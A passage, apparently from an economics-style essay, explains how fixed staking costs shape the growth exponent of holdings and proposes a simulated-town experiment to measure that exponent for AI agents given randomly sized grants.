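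Fixed costs have the opposite effect. Suppose staking pays 5% a year and running the computer it requires costs 50 coins a year. A holder with 2,000 coins makes a profit of 50, one with 20,000 makes 950, and one with 200,000 makes 9,950. The first tenfold increase in holdings multiplies the profit by 19, which corresponds to γ = 1.28. The second multiplies it by only 10.5, which corresponds to γ = 1.02. The kernel is superlinear for small holders and nearly linear for large ones, so large holders grow by a higher percentage each year than small ones, but at about the same rate as each other. Small holders can avoid most of the disadvantage by sharing a computer through a stake pool.

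Kondor and colleagues' sublinear kernel for people's Bitcoin balances is still the closest direct measurement for any kind of holdings. To estimate γ for AI agents, researchers could extend the simulated town experiment by giving randomly chosen agents different amounts of money, letting them spend it on computing power, advertising or copies of themselves, and comparing what they earned afterwards. If agents with ten times the grant earned more than ten times as much extra income, the kernel would be superlinear over that range. The largest grants would have to match the market leaders' holdings, because an exponent measured among small agents may not apply to large ones.
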